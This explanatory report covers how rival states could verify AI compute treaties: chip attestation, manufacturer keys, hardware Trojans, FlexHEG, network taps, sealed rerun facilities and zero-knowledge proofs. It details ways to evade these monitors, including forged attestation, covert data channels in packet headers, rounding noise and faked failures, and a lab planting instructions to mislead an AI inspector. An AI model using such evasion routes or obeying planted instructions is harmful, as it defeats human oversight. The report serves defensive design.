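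Gloria Z suggests combining several kinds of evidence. The verifier could request, without warning, a quick calculation from a GPU using the approved weights. If the lab had removed those weights to make room for another model, the answer would arrive late. Rerunning some of the declared jobs could catch a lab that overstated how much computing they took to hide other work. Readings of power use and network traffic could also help check the log. Gloria Z still lists completeness as a problem without a settled design.

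A counter inside the chip would give more direct evidence. H100s already count operations and memory use, but Ansari points out that engineers built these counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. More detailed measurements can also leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's protected mode disables some timing and performance tools for this reason. A treaty would probably need a new counter that reports accurate totals but reveals little about the work behind them.

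### Who inspects the approved program?

A matching fingerprint shows that a machine loaded the agreed program, but that program might still break the rules because of a programming error or a hidden command that turns off the log. Someone has to read the source code that programmers wrote and confirm that the program on the machine came from it. The most convincing method is to let the verifier build the program independently and compare the fingerprints. Gloria Z notes that many programs do not yet come out identical each time they are built, and that companies often rely on a trusted service to build them instead.

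The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects how the program behaves. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system, it warned against leaving things out of the measurement, such as settings the operator supplies separately. If an unmeasured setting could disable logging in a treaty's monitoring program, the operator could turn logging off and the signed report would still look correct. A smaller program is easier to check, so designers try to leave out features such as remote login.

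Inspecting the code can expose secrets that TEEs were supposed to protect. The program that runs a frontier model may contain valuable methods for making it faster or cheaper, and training code contains even more of the lab's algorithmic secrets.

One possible solution is to separate the monitoring program from the secret code. Schnabl and colleagues run the model inside a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps it from interfering with the program that measures files and signs results. Inspectors would then need to see only the monitoring program. But in their design the model's code can be public, and only the weights have to stay secret. If a lab also hid the code, inspectors could check which files went into the sandbox and what came out, but might not know what happened inside. Gloria Z leaves open whether inspectors could judge such a system with important parts missing.

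The problem is easier to manage if the rule covers only which models may answer users. A lab could agree to run those models with open-source software and accept some loss of efficiency. If the rule covers training methods, the secret code is itself the evidence. An automated checker inside a TEE might examine the code and release only a pass or fail, much as Schnabl and colleagues' system releases only a test result. Both governments would then have to trust the checker's analysis of complex software that its developers might have designed to fool the checker.

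## Why might a rival state not believe the chip?

Every step of attestation assumes that the chip's signed report is true. That assumption is fairly safe for a bank that rents a TEE from a cloud company. Gloria Z explains that designers of these systems mainly wanted to stop system administrators from reading customers' data, or providers from cutting corners to save money. A cloud provider would lose customers if it were caught, and it has little reason to break into its own processors.

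Under a treaty, the operator may be a state that wants to train a forbidden model in secret. It can examine the machines before any inspector arrives, pressure the companies that make the chips, and use its intelligence services. The verifier therefore worries that the chip's report is false. The verifier is also a state, with its own reasons to spy, so the operator worries that the chip secretly sends out more than the report.

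How serious each worry is depends on who made the chip. If the United States and China checked each other, they might have these suspicions:

| Chip and location | What the verifier might suspect | What the operator might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| **American chip in China** | China has tampered with the machine | The chip leaks secrets to the United States or lets it switch the chip off |
| **Chinese chip in China** | China has tampered with the machine, altered the design or signed false reports | Little about the chip itself |
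| **American chip in the United States** | The United States has done the same | Little about the chip itself |

A verifier can more easily trust a chip from its own country, but the operator will find that chip harder to accept. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Chinese data centres will therefore probably rely more on Chinese chips, and American verifiers would have to trust reports signed with a Chinese company's keys.

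### Physical possession

Gu and colleagues describe the attacker that Nvidia's protected GPUs are supposed to withstand. This attacker may control the server's operating system, load different built-in software onto a GPU, or pull the GPU out of the machine. But the threat model leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside, partly because the attempt would probably destroy the chip. That risk would deter a dishonest cloud company more than a state, which could afford to ruin many chips while it practised.

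In 2025 researchers published attacks that used cheap equipment to forge attestation reports on machines they could physically reach.

The number of chips a cheater would have to compromise depends on its aim. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that secretly training a large model would require compromising many chips. A few might be enough to break rules about adapting or deploying an existing model, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model's weights.

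Gloria Z thinks the many known weaknesses could be fixed with years of testing by friendly attackers. Some repairs would slow the chips down, because the flaws come from features that make processors faster. Each new discovery would also cast doubt on the chip's earlier reports, since the operator might have found the flaw first and used it to falsify them. Installing an update is enough for a cloud customer, but a treaty verifier would also have to ask what the cluster had been doing for the past year.

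### The manufacturer's keys

A cheating state might be able to forge a chip's report even if nobody could break into the chip. Gloria Z notes that anyone who obtained the secret key that Nvidia, Intel or AMD had burned into a chip, or who could certify a false key, could in principle sign a report about software that never ran. The forger would not need the chip, and the report would pass all the verifier's checks on the signature.

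A government could forge the chip's signatures by stealing the keys, recruiting an employee, or ordering a company in its own country to cooperate. The verifier could not directly test for any of this, because a copied key leaves no mark on the chip and produces valid signatures. Gloria Z therefore thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on manufacturers based in one country.

A physically unclonable function might reduce the problem. This circuit derives a chip's key from tiny random variations in its silicon, so the manufacturer does not have to create the key and burn it in. But somebody still has to certify which keys come from genuine chips, and they could certify a fake.

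### Hidden changes in the silicon

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available methods for checking chips from design through manufacture and finds that none gives enough protection by itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) summarises three of the attacks in the survey. A supplier could hide something in a ready-made piece of circuit design, a factory could alter the chemical treatment of some transistors, or somebody could swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging. Software updates cannot repair such a chip once it is in use.

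Engineers call these hidden changes hardware Trojans. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. *Integrity at Every Link*, by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, reports that nobody has conclusively documented a Trojan in practice. This may mean that attackers have easier methods, but it is only limited reassurance, because a state that had successfully planted one would have kept quiet about it.

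Thorough inspection may also destroy the evidence. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* assumes that any analysis ruins the chip, and leaves open how inspectors could prove their findings to anyone else. If American inspectors announced that a Chinese chip contained a hidden circuit, China could accuse them of inventing it, and nobody could repeat the test on the same chip.

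### China's dispute with Nvidia

China has already raised doubts of this kind about an American chip. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had claimed Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely.

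Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. It later argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, but outsiders could not fully check Nvidia's denial either, because much of the chips' design is secret.

The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China, as Nellis reported for Reuters. A House committee advanced it in March 2026, a week after a Super Micro Computer co-founder was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

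The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Faisal reported that the act would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

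Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cited an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but a state could move the chip to a hidden site in the next town without the check detecting it.

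The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that checks based on timed signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This may be true of the signals themselves, which don't have to reveal much besides distance. But China's regulator was also worried about what else an American chip might do, and the signals provide no evidence about that. If a treaty reused these checks, China would have to trust a tool that the United States had developed to keep advanced chips out of China.

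### Open designs and shared keys

Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough for a treaty. Chip companies compromise on security testing to release products quickly, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge the result. An open design, whose plans anyone can study, would avoid some of these problems. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open projects for the small security components that check software and protect keys. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open designs but became more hopeful after seeing companies support such projects and some of the designs reach commercial products.

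Open plans let reviewers search for flaws and give inspectors something to compare with a finished chip. But the plans do not show that the factory followed them, and reviewers may miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put weaknesses into two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the security parts together and justify every choice in detail, which would make a choice with an ulterior motive easier to spot.

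Rival blocs that could not work together might each build their own security processor. In another of Aarne and Petrie's designs, everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. To forge a report, a state would then have to corrupt the other bloc's processor as well as its own. If each processor signed with keys from its own bloc, no single manufacturer could certify a false report. Other countries could trust the result too, provided the two blocs did not collude.

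Duplicating the processors would raise their cost, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost would be bearable. A bigger difficulty is that either bloc might be able to shut down the other's data centres by making its own processor produce the wrong output. The part that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

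### Guards and seals

Commercial data centres already use locked cages and cameras to stop rogue employees from tampering with machines. Under a treaty, the operator could not be the only one guarding them. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras that a trusted party installs, random inspections for signs of tampering, and a log inside each device that records when it was on. The operator would have to explain any period when a chip was off, because someone might have tampered with it then. Failed devices could go to a trusted facility for destruction.

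*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would physically monitor machines, disconnect them from outside networks, and repeat computations on several different trusted systems so that the result did not depend on one design. But guards protect a machine only after they arrive, so if a state could reach the chips earlier, inspectors would need to track the chips from the factory.

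No casing is certain to resist a state that has unlimited time with the device. Ansari therefore argues that a treaty should require tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered with it, rather than tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. Tamper evidence suits a limit on training because a large run takes weeks or months, during which an inspector may find the damage. It protects model weights less well, since a thief who breaks into one device may have copied the model long before anyone checks the device.

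Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want the enclosures it made to be as hard to open as possible. They would not have the blocs make each other's security processors, because a deliberate flaw might let one bloc restrict how the other used its chips.

### FlexHEG

A more ambitious proposal would build many of these protections into one device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which would seal a powerful AI chip in a secure box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This "guarantee processor" could prove that the chip had stayed within a compute limit, or stop it from exceeding it, without revealing what the chip was computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie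 and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the hardware into new chips and adding it to existing ones.

If the processor monitored everything, its reports would also cover programs that an ordinary TEE's report omits. But both states would have to trust the people who made it. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc in the factories, locking production equipment to the agreed design, and sending finished chips to randomly chosen test sites. Customers would also receive randomly selected chips, so that a state could not arrange to buy all the chips from a corrupted batch.

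Inspectors would then examine a small random sample in detail. If they examine a fraction *p* of all chips and *n* chips are corrupt, the chance that they pick at least one corrupt chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose inspectors examine one chip in 1,000. They have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one corrupt chip if there are 1,000 of them, but only about 10 per cent if there are 100. If the inspectors recognise the change in a corrupt chip only half the time, their chance of catching at least one of the 1,000 falls to 39 per cent.

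Sampling therefore works better when the treaty's limit is higher. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could reach MIRI's limit in about a month, and a state would have a 37 per cent chance of getting that many corrupt chips past the sampling, even if inspectors recognised every corrupt chip they picked. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about 79,000 such chips a year, and inspectors would almost certainly pick at least one of them.

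FlexHEG is still a concept. Ansari reports that nobody has published how much performance would suffer if a guarantee processor had to handle everything entering and leaving an AI chip. The processor would also be a single point of failure. Development and rollout would take five and a half to eight years, so even if work began at the end of 2026, a treaty could not rely widely on such hardware until some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, Aarne and Petrie propose registering existing chips and trying to add the new hardware to some of them.

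Ansari also describes a design that spreads up to 10,000 tiny licence-checking circuits across the chip, using less than 1 per cent of the transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits instead of one processor, but no tamper-proof casing would protect them. Whoever issued the licences could refuse to renew them, which would create the kind of off switch that worried China's regulator.

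### Which doubts can engineers remove?

Preventing physical attacks is mainly an engineering problem. Better casings, software updates and guards can make attacks harder, and testers can measure progress by trying to break into the device.

Open chip designs and random sampling reduce the risk of hidden changes, but a government that does not do the tests itself has to trust whoever does. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and think neutral third-party authorities could help. The United States and China would first have to agree on who counts as neutral.

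Control of the keys is mostly a question of political trust. Engineers can divide the keys between rivals, but they cannot prove by measurement that a government has never forced a manufacturer to sign a false report, or will not do so next year.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that verification could fail simply because states think subversion is too likely, even if nobody has tampered with a chip. States might then demand to see every job the chips run, and the labs would lose the secrecy that the hardware was supposed to preserve. The last resort would be a complete shutdown.

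## Can two states verify each other without a chip they both trust?

If two governments cannot agree on a chip to trust, each could use its own chips to check the other's results. Several 2026 designs for verification systems use this approach. They draw on the experience of nuclear arms controllers, who spent three decades looking for an electronic device that both sides would trust.

### What happened to nuclear information barriers?

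Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors must confirm that the objects entering the dismantling plant are real warheads. A radiation detector could do this, but a detailed reading would also reveal the weapon's design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, devices that take the reading, analyse it internally and show the inspector only a yes or a no.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes two of them. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that inspectors could examine completely. TRIS used custom hardware for a single task, analyzing a compressed radiation reading.

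In 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated an information barrier for Russian officials, using a real weapon component. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such equipment for inspecting surplus weapons material, but the governments never put it into service. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

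Politics was part of the reason, but the electronics were also hard to trust. The host worries that the device secretly records the weapon's design, and the inspector worries that the host has hidden a switch in it that makes the result always yes. Cankaya reports that researchers never got beyond extremely simple chips, and quotes a review to the effect that there was no known accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. Physicists at Princeton built a barrier that runs on the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II, partly because its makers could not have foreseen this use.

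Checking a frontier model takes far more computing than a 1970s processor can supply. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers stop trying to build a powerful processor that two rival governments both trust. Instead, each government would trust only its own processors, and the two would jointly inspect only simple parts that do no computing, such as optical fibre.

### How would the cables be monitored?

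Suppose a Chinese lab is the prover and the United States is the verifier. The lab's AI chips sit in a guarded area whose only connections to the outside are monitored cables. When the chips are answering users' requests, the area can be small enough to hold only a few hundred of them. American data centres would have the same equipment, with the roles reversed.

A user's question enters through one of these cables and passes a network tap, a device belonging to the verifier that copies the traffic. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the American government. These hashes are commitments, which fix what the traffic was without revealing it. The tap does not interpret the traffic, so it treats a chatbot's answer and a software update alike. Cankaya wants it this simple so that hackers have almost nothing to attack.

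The lab keeps the plaintext (the readable traffic) or the means to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest that lists what each stretch of traffic contained.

China now needs to know that the American tap sends out nothing except hashes, so the outgoing fibre passes through an optical splitter. In its simplest form, this is two glass fibres fused together so that the light divides between them. Inspectors from both countries can examine the splitter under a microscope. It gives the lab a copy of everything the tap sends, which the lab compares with hashes it recalculates from its own record of the traffic. If the two sets differ, the lab knows something is wrong.

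The tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its signals. To prevent this, the lab's equipment receives the hashes and resends them on its own schedule. But the lab could then alter them, so another splitter returns a copy to the tap, which compares it with what it sent.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, deals with messages that the lab might hide in its own traffic. Each packet has a header with details such as a connection number. Some of these numbers are supposed to be random, so the lab could use them to carry secret data. To prevent this, an "active warden" in the device overwrites them with new random numbers.

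A state that chose the new numbers alone could hide a message in them, so the two states generate them together. Each state's device commits to a number before either reveals its own. The warden then compares the two numbers in binary, writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match. If the lab's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picks its number at random.

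### What happens in the sealed facility?

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks the lab to account for them. The lab puts the matching plaintext into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. In Cankaya's preferred plan, the facility contains at least three small computer clusters with hardware and software from different sources. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters connect to the outside only through monitored links.

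Each cluster does the same work:

1. It hashes the plaintext and checks that the result matches the commitment.
2. It reruns the model on the recorded question, using the weights and settings that the lab declared, and compares the answer with the recorded one.
3. It checks whether the work obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on the approved list.

The clusters then compare their results, and nothing leaves the facility unless the results match. Both governments receive the same short message. If everything was in order, it might contain only the hashes the clusters checked.

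Rerunning a large model requires powerful AI chips, which the two states may not both trust. Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted computer in charge of an untrusted AI chip. The computer gives the chip the model and the question, but not the answer that the lab recorded. Without that answer, a corrupt chip cannot fake a match.

Checking the model against a list is easy, but judging what somebody used it for is much harder. If a rule forbade secret influence campaigns, for instance, keyword searches would miss many of them. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the plaintext inside the facility. He cites Agentic Witnessing, a system in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That system relies on trusted execution environments, whose weaknesses make them a poor basis for a treaty, but the same software could run in the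 sealed facility. A cheating lab might plant instructions in its files to mislead the AI inspector, and nobody has shown that such inspectors can reliably resist this.

The verifier can recheck old records when better inspection software appears, so a cheat would have to fool future tools as well as current ones. But this requires the lab to store its customers' conversations, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the agreement requires. Many customers would prefer the lab to delete them, and the archive would be an attractive target for thieves.

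### How many records must the verifier check?

The verifier does not have to check much of the traffic. Let *p* be the share of records that the lab has misreported, and let *k* be the number that the verifier checks at random. Each check has a 1 − *p* chance of landing on an honest record. The chance that at least one check lands on a false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a lab that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. If the verifier checks 3,200 records, the chance that none is false is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 4 per cent, so the verifier has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

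| Records checked | Chance of finding 1% misreporting | Chance of finding 0.1% | Chance of finding 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| **1,000** | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| **3,200** | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| **10,000** | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

These chances hardly depend on the total number of records. In another of Cankaya's examples, a company with 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day, so 3,200 checks would cover about one in five million. The verifier could also spread the checks over time. At 100 a day, it would reach the same 96 per cent in 32 days, provided the lab kept cheating at the same rate.

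For a large cluster, however, 0.1 per cent is a lot of computing. The cluster of 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example could perform about 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. One-thousandth of that is 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is below the size at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban a run, but 32 times the size at which it would require approval. If the number of false records were proportional to the amount of hidden computing, the verifier would need about 96,000 checks in the year, or only about 260 a day, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a hidden run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

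The formula also assumes that the clusters detect every false record they check. If they detected only half, the verifier would need roughly twice as many checks. Random checks are also poor at catching a one-time violation. If the lab hid it in a single record among a billion, 3,200 checks would almost certainly miss it.

### Why is a hidden cheat easier to deter?

Governments with the best hackers can probably break into almost any computer system eventually. But Cankaya argues that verification doesn't need perfect defences, because a state that cheats on an agreement usually wants the other side to believe it is complying.

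A covert cheat has to escape detection every time, whereas an open attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If each dishonest act has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that the verifier discovers at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 per cent. The verifier can also add different kinds of checks, and the cheat has to avoid them all.

The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call this opponent a covert adversary. They consider it deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds its expected gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman's condition for keeping an arms agreement has the same form. A moderate chance of detection can therefore be enough to deter cheating if a state that is caught would lose a valuable agreement.

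Disabling the tap would not help the cheat much, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The cheat would have to make the tap produce false hashes that still matched the stored records months later. But the cheat could rehearse this attack on copies of the equipment and wait to use it until it worked reliably. Cankaya relies on guards, random inspections and several independent defences to make the attack difficult.

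Deterrence also fails if nobody is willing to accuse the cheater. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, notes that states have historically not demanded formal challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. That would help when a third country is under suspicion, but when the United States and China are checking each other, the accused is itself a great power, and an automatic inspection still needs its permission.

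Daley adds that the verifier must discover a violation in time. If it learns of a forbidden training run only after the lab has finished and copied the model, punishing the lab will not undo the damage. A random audit of old records is better at deterring a violation than at stopping one in progress.

### How do taps compare with other kinds of evidence?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself, but that several together would be more reliable.

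| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | AI chips record their own activity | States may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| **Analog sensors** | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, while trusted chips rerun some of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and the analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
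| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations confidentially | The result depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | The work is adversarial, and third parties cannot easily check the findings |

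The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, while the three technical ones need much more research.

Cankaya's system belongs mainly to the second layer, but by default it taps the cables that leave the guarded area rather than the faster links between chips. These outer taps are cheaper and capture words that an inspector can interpret. The links between chips carry mostly tables of numbers, but those numbers would give more direct evidence of a secret training run.

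The layers can also strengthen each other. Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter gives a fairly tight limit on hidden computing only if the verifier can also rerun the declared work. A sealed facility would allow that rerun without showing the verifier the lab's code. But if the taps and the meters depended on the same facility, anyone who corrupted it could defeat both layers.

### Should the facility be on neutral ground?

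The Oxford proposal also separates recording from checking. Harack and colleagues would install simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and do the checks in a "mutually verified" data centre. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the latter as a secure, neutral facility that both sides oversee. The prover would take its original data there, and the commitments would show whether the data was genuine.

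Cankaya prefers a sealed facility at each site because confidential data would never leave the prover's premises, even in encrypted form. But each facility adds a place where secrets could leak. One neutral centre would be easier to guard than dozens of small facilities, although the prover would have to transport its most valuable data there safely. Cankaya leaves open which arrangement the authorities would consider secure enough.

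Harack points out that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might contain dangerous knowledge, and if the prover knew the questions in advance, it could train the model to pass. In Cankaya's design, the prover can observe what the verifier sends into the facility, and each side's cluster receives the same inputs. That reassures the prover but makes it difficult to keep tests secret, so an agreement that depended on secret tests would need further protection.

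Organisations on good terms have already achieved mutual privacy on a small scale. Harack describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a non-profit, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing their data to each other. Harack thinks the method could already work at scale for commercial models, but it relied on commercial trusted hardware, and he would not assume that such hardware could protect state secrets from a major power.

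### Could mathematics replace the facility?

A zero-knowledge proof would let the lab show that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data. The lab would prove that the model it had committed to produced the recorded answer when given the recorded question. The verifier could check the proof on its own computer. None of the verifier's devices would handle the lab's plaintext, so this part of the process would no longer need a sealed facility.

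The difficulty is that proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The same GPU could do the calculation without a proof in less than a second. At 803 seconds per proof, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day.

Proving every answer is therefore infeasible, but proving a random sample takes far less computation. Cankaya calculates that the company with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them, or 0.05 per cent, and prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 GPUs. This assumes that the computation needed for each proof keeps growing only with the square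 root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests on much smaller models.

These proofs face other obstacles besides cost. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the one the user received. Most current systems also require the lab to reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which a competitor would like to know. A proof that one calculation was correct also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier would still need the taps and guards. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan that could replace the sealed facility if the technology matures.

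In a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, the methods here fit roughly into these groups. Inspections and interviews are oversight, zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest case of proof, and taps and sealed facilities are infrastructure. They treat the approaches as complementary and note that the mechanisms differ in maturity. Cankaya's system combines all three, because the taps need human guards and the checks could eventually use proofs.

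### How much can a yes or no give away?

Even a system that releases only pass or fail reveals some information. Daley cites minimal-disclosure tests on six narrow tasks. These tests show that engineers can measure and reduce such leaks, but they do not show that the leaks would stay small across a whole agreement.

Each answer from a pass-or-fail system carries at most one bit of information, so 3,200 checks a day can leak at most 400 bytes. At that rate, a spy who controlled every answer would need millions of years to copy a two-terabyte model.

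Small secrets, such as a 256-bit encryption key, are much more exposed. A corrupt cluster could leak one bit by choosing whether to fail, even if the other clusters prevented it from releasing a false answer. Cankaya would therefore set a limit on such faults and investigate if the verifier's equipment exceeded it. He considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious, because the facility handles model weights and customer data.

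The commitments may also reveal how busy the data centre is, since more traffic normally produces more hashes. The lab could hide the pattern by sending the same number of hashes every hour, adding meaningless traffic to fill the gaps, but that would give the verifier more records to check.

### Can the lab reproduce its own work exactly?

The sealed facility depends on getting the same answer twice, which is hard because computers round numbers, and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens with the next 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip adds a huge number of values, and the order can depend on how many users' questions it is processing together. The resulting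 small differences can change a word in the answer.

If the clusters accept small differences, a cheating lab can use those differences to smuggle out data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that about 0.1 bits could escape with every token. If the lab controlled every answer and the cluster worked at full capacity, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak about 40 megabits a second. That is five times the outgoing data limit proposed in AI 2040, and enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

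The lab could avoid the problem by recording everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions, and the number of questions in each batch. A cluster could then imitate the original calculation step by step. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but his program is slow. DeepSeek has released software that gives repeatable results for a frontier model, and reports little loss of speed.

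*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* handles imperfect matches differently, by measuring how well a permitted calculation predicts each token that left the data centre. If the prediction is very good, the output leaves little room for a hidden message. The verifier could then put a limit on the unexplained information without requiring every answer to match exactly.

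These methods are easiest to apply when a model is answering users, because each answer is a separate piece of work. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so the guarded area may have to include the entire cluster. The alternative is to put taps on the fast links inside the cluster. Cankaya thinks these taps would probably have to sample the traffic, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work reliably at such speeds. The design is therefore least developed for training, which is what states would most need to check under a compute limit or pause.

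### How can the verifier tell a fault from fraud?

A failed check might mean that the lab cheated, that a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory, or that the inspection software had a bug. Using figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If one honest record in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, a verifier that made 3,200 checks a day would see a failure about every three days. If it treated each failure as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. But if it always accepted hardware faults as the explanation, a cheater could use the same excuse.

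A lab might even send messages by faking failures. It could convey up to 13 bits per failure by choosing where the answer breaks off. At the normal failure rate, this would amount to about a kilobit a day.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn how often innocent failures occur. The two states would also agree on a series of investigations, each revealing more than the last, that would end by attributing a failure to technical error or deliberate cheating. Nobody has worked out such a procedure. At some stage it would probably require the lab to disclose information the system was designed to protect, so a state could provoke suspicious failures to get that information.

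### Who guards the site?

The taps are supposed to stop the lab from getting the results of secret computing out, though they do not directly prevent the computing itself. This works only if the cables are the only way out. The guards would have to control who enters and which devices they touch, and sensors would have to detect radio and sound signals. A lab might also send data through the building's power lines, so Cankaya recommends filters and radio jamming.

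He does not think anyone can reduce these leaks to zero. His target is less than a few kilobits a second, which would make copying a large model impractical. But a lab that secretly compared two training methods might need to send out only one bit to report which worked better. The verifier would need additional evidence, such as a full account of how busy the chips were, to detect this kind of research.

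The sealed facility needs even stricter protection, because it gives the verifier's equipment access to the lab's secrets. It might occupy only three racks, so it is more realistic to guard it intensively than to guard a whole data centre that way. Strong security is part of the verification system, because without it both the evidence and the secrets are at risk.

Security and verification can still conflict over details. Participants at a workshop in Berkeley identified possible problems with SL5's requirements for encrypting network traffic (Cankaya, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*). A tap is most useful where the traffic is readable, while a security engineer wants to encrypt the traffic along as much of its route as possible. The tap could instead hash the encrypted traffic, and the lab could store the keys for later checks. But if the lab could choose the keys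 freely, it might hide messages in them.

### What has anyone tested?

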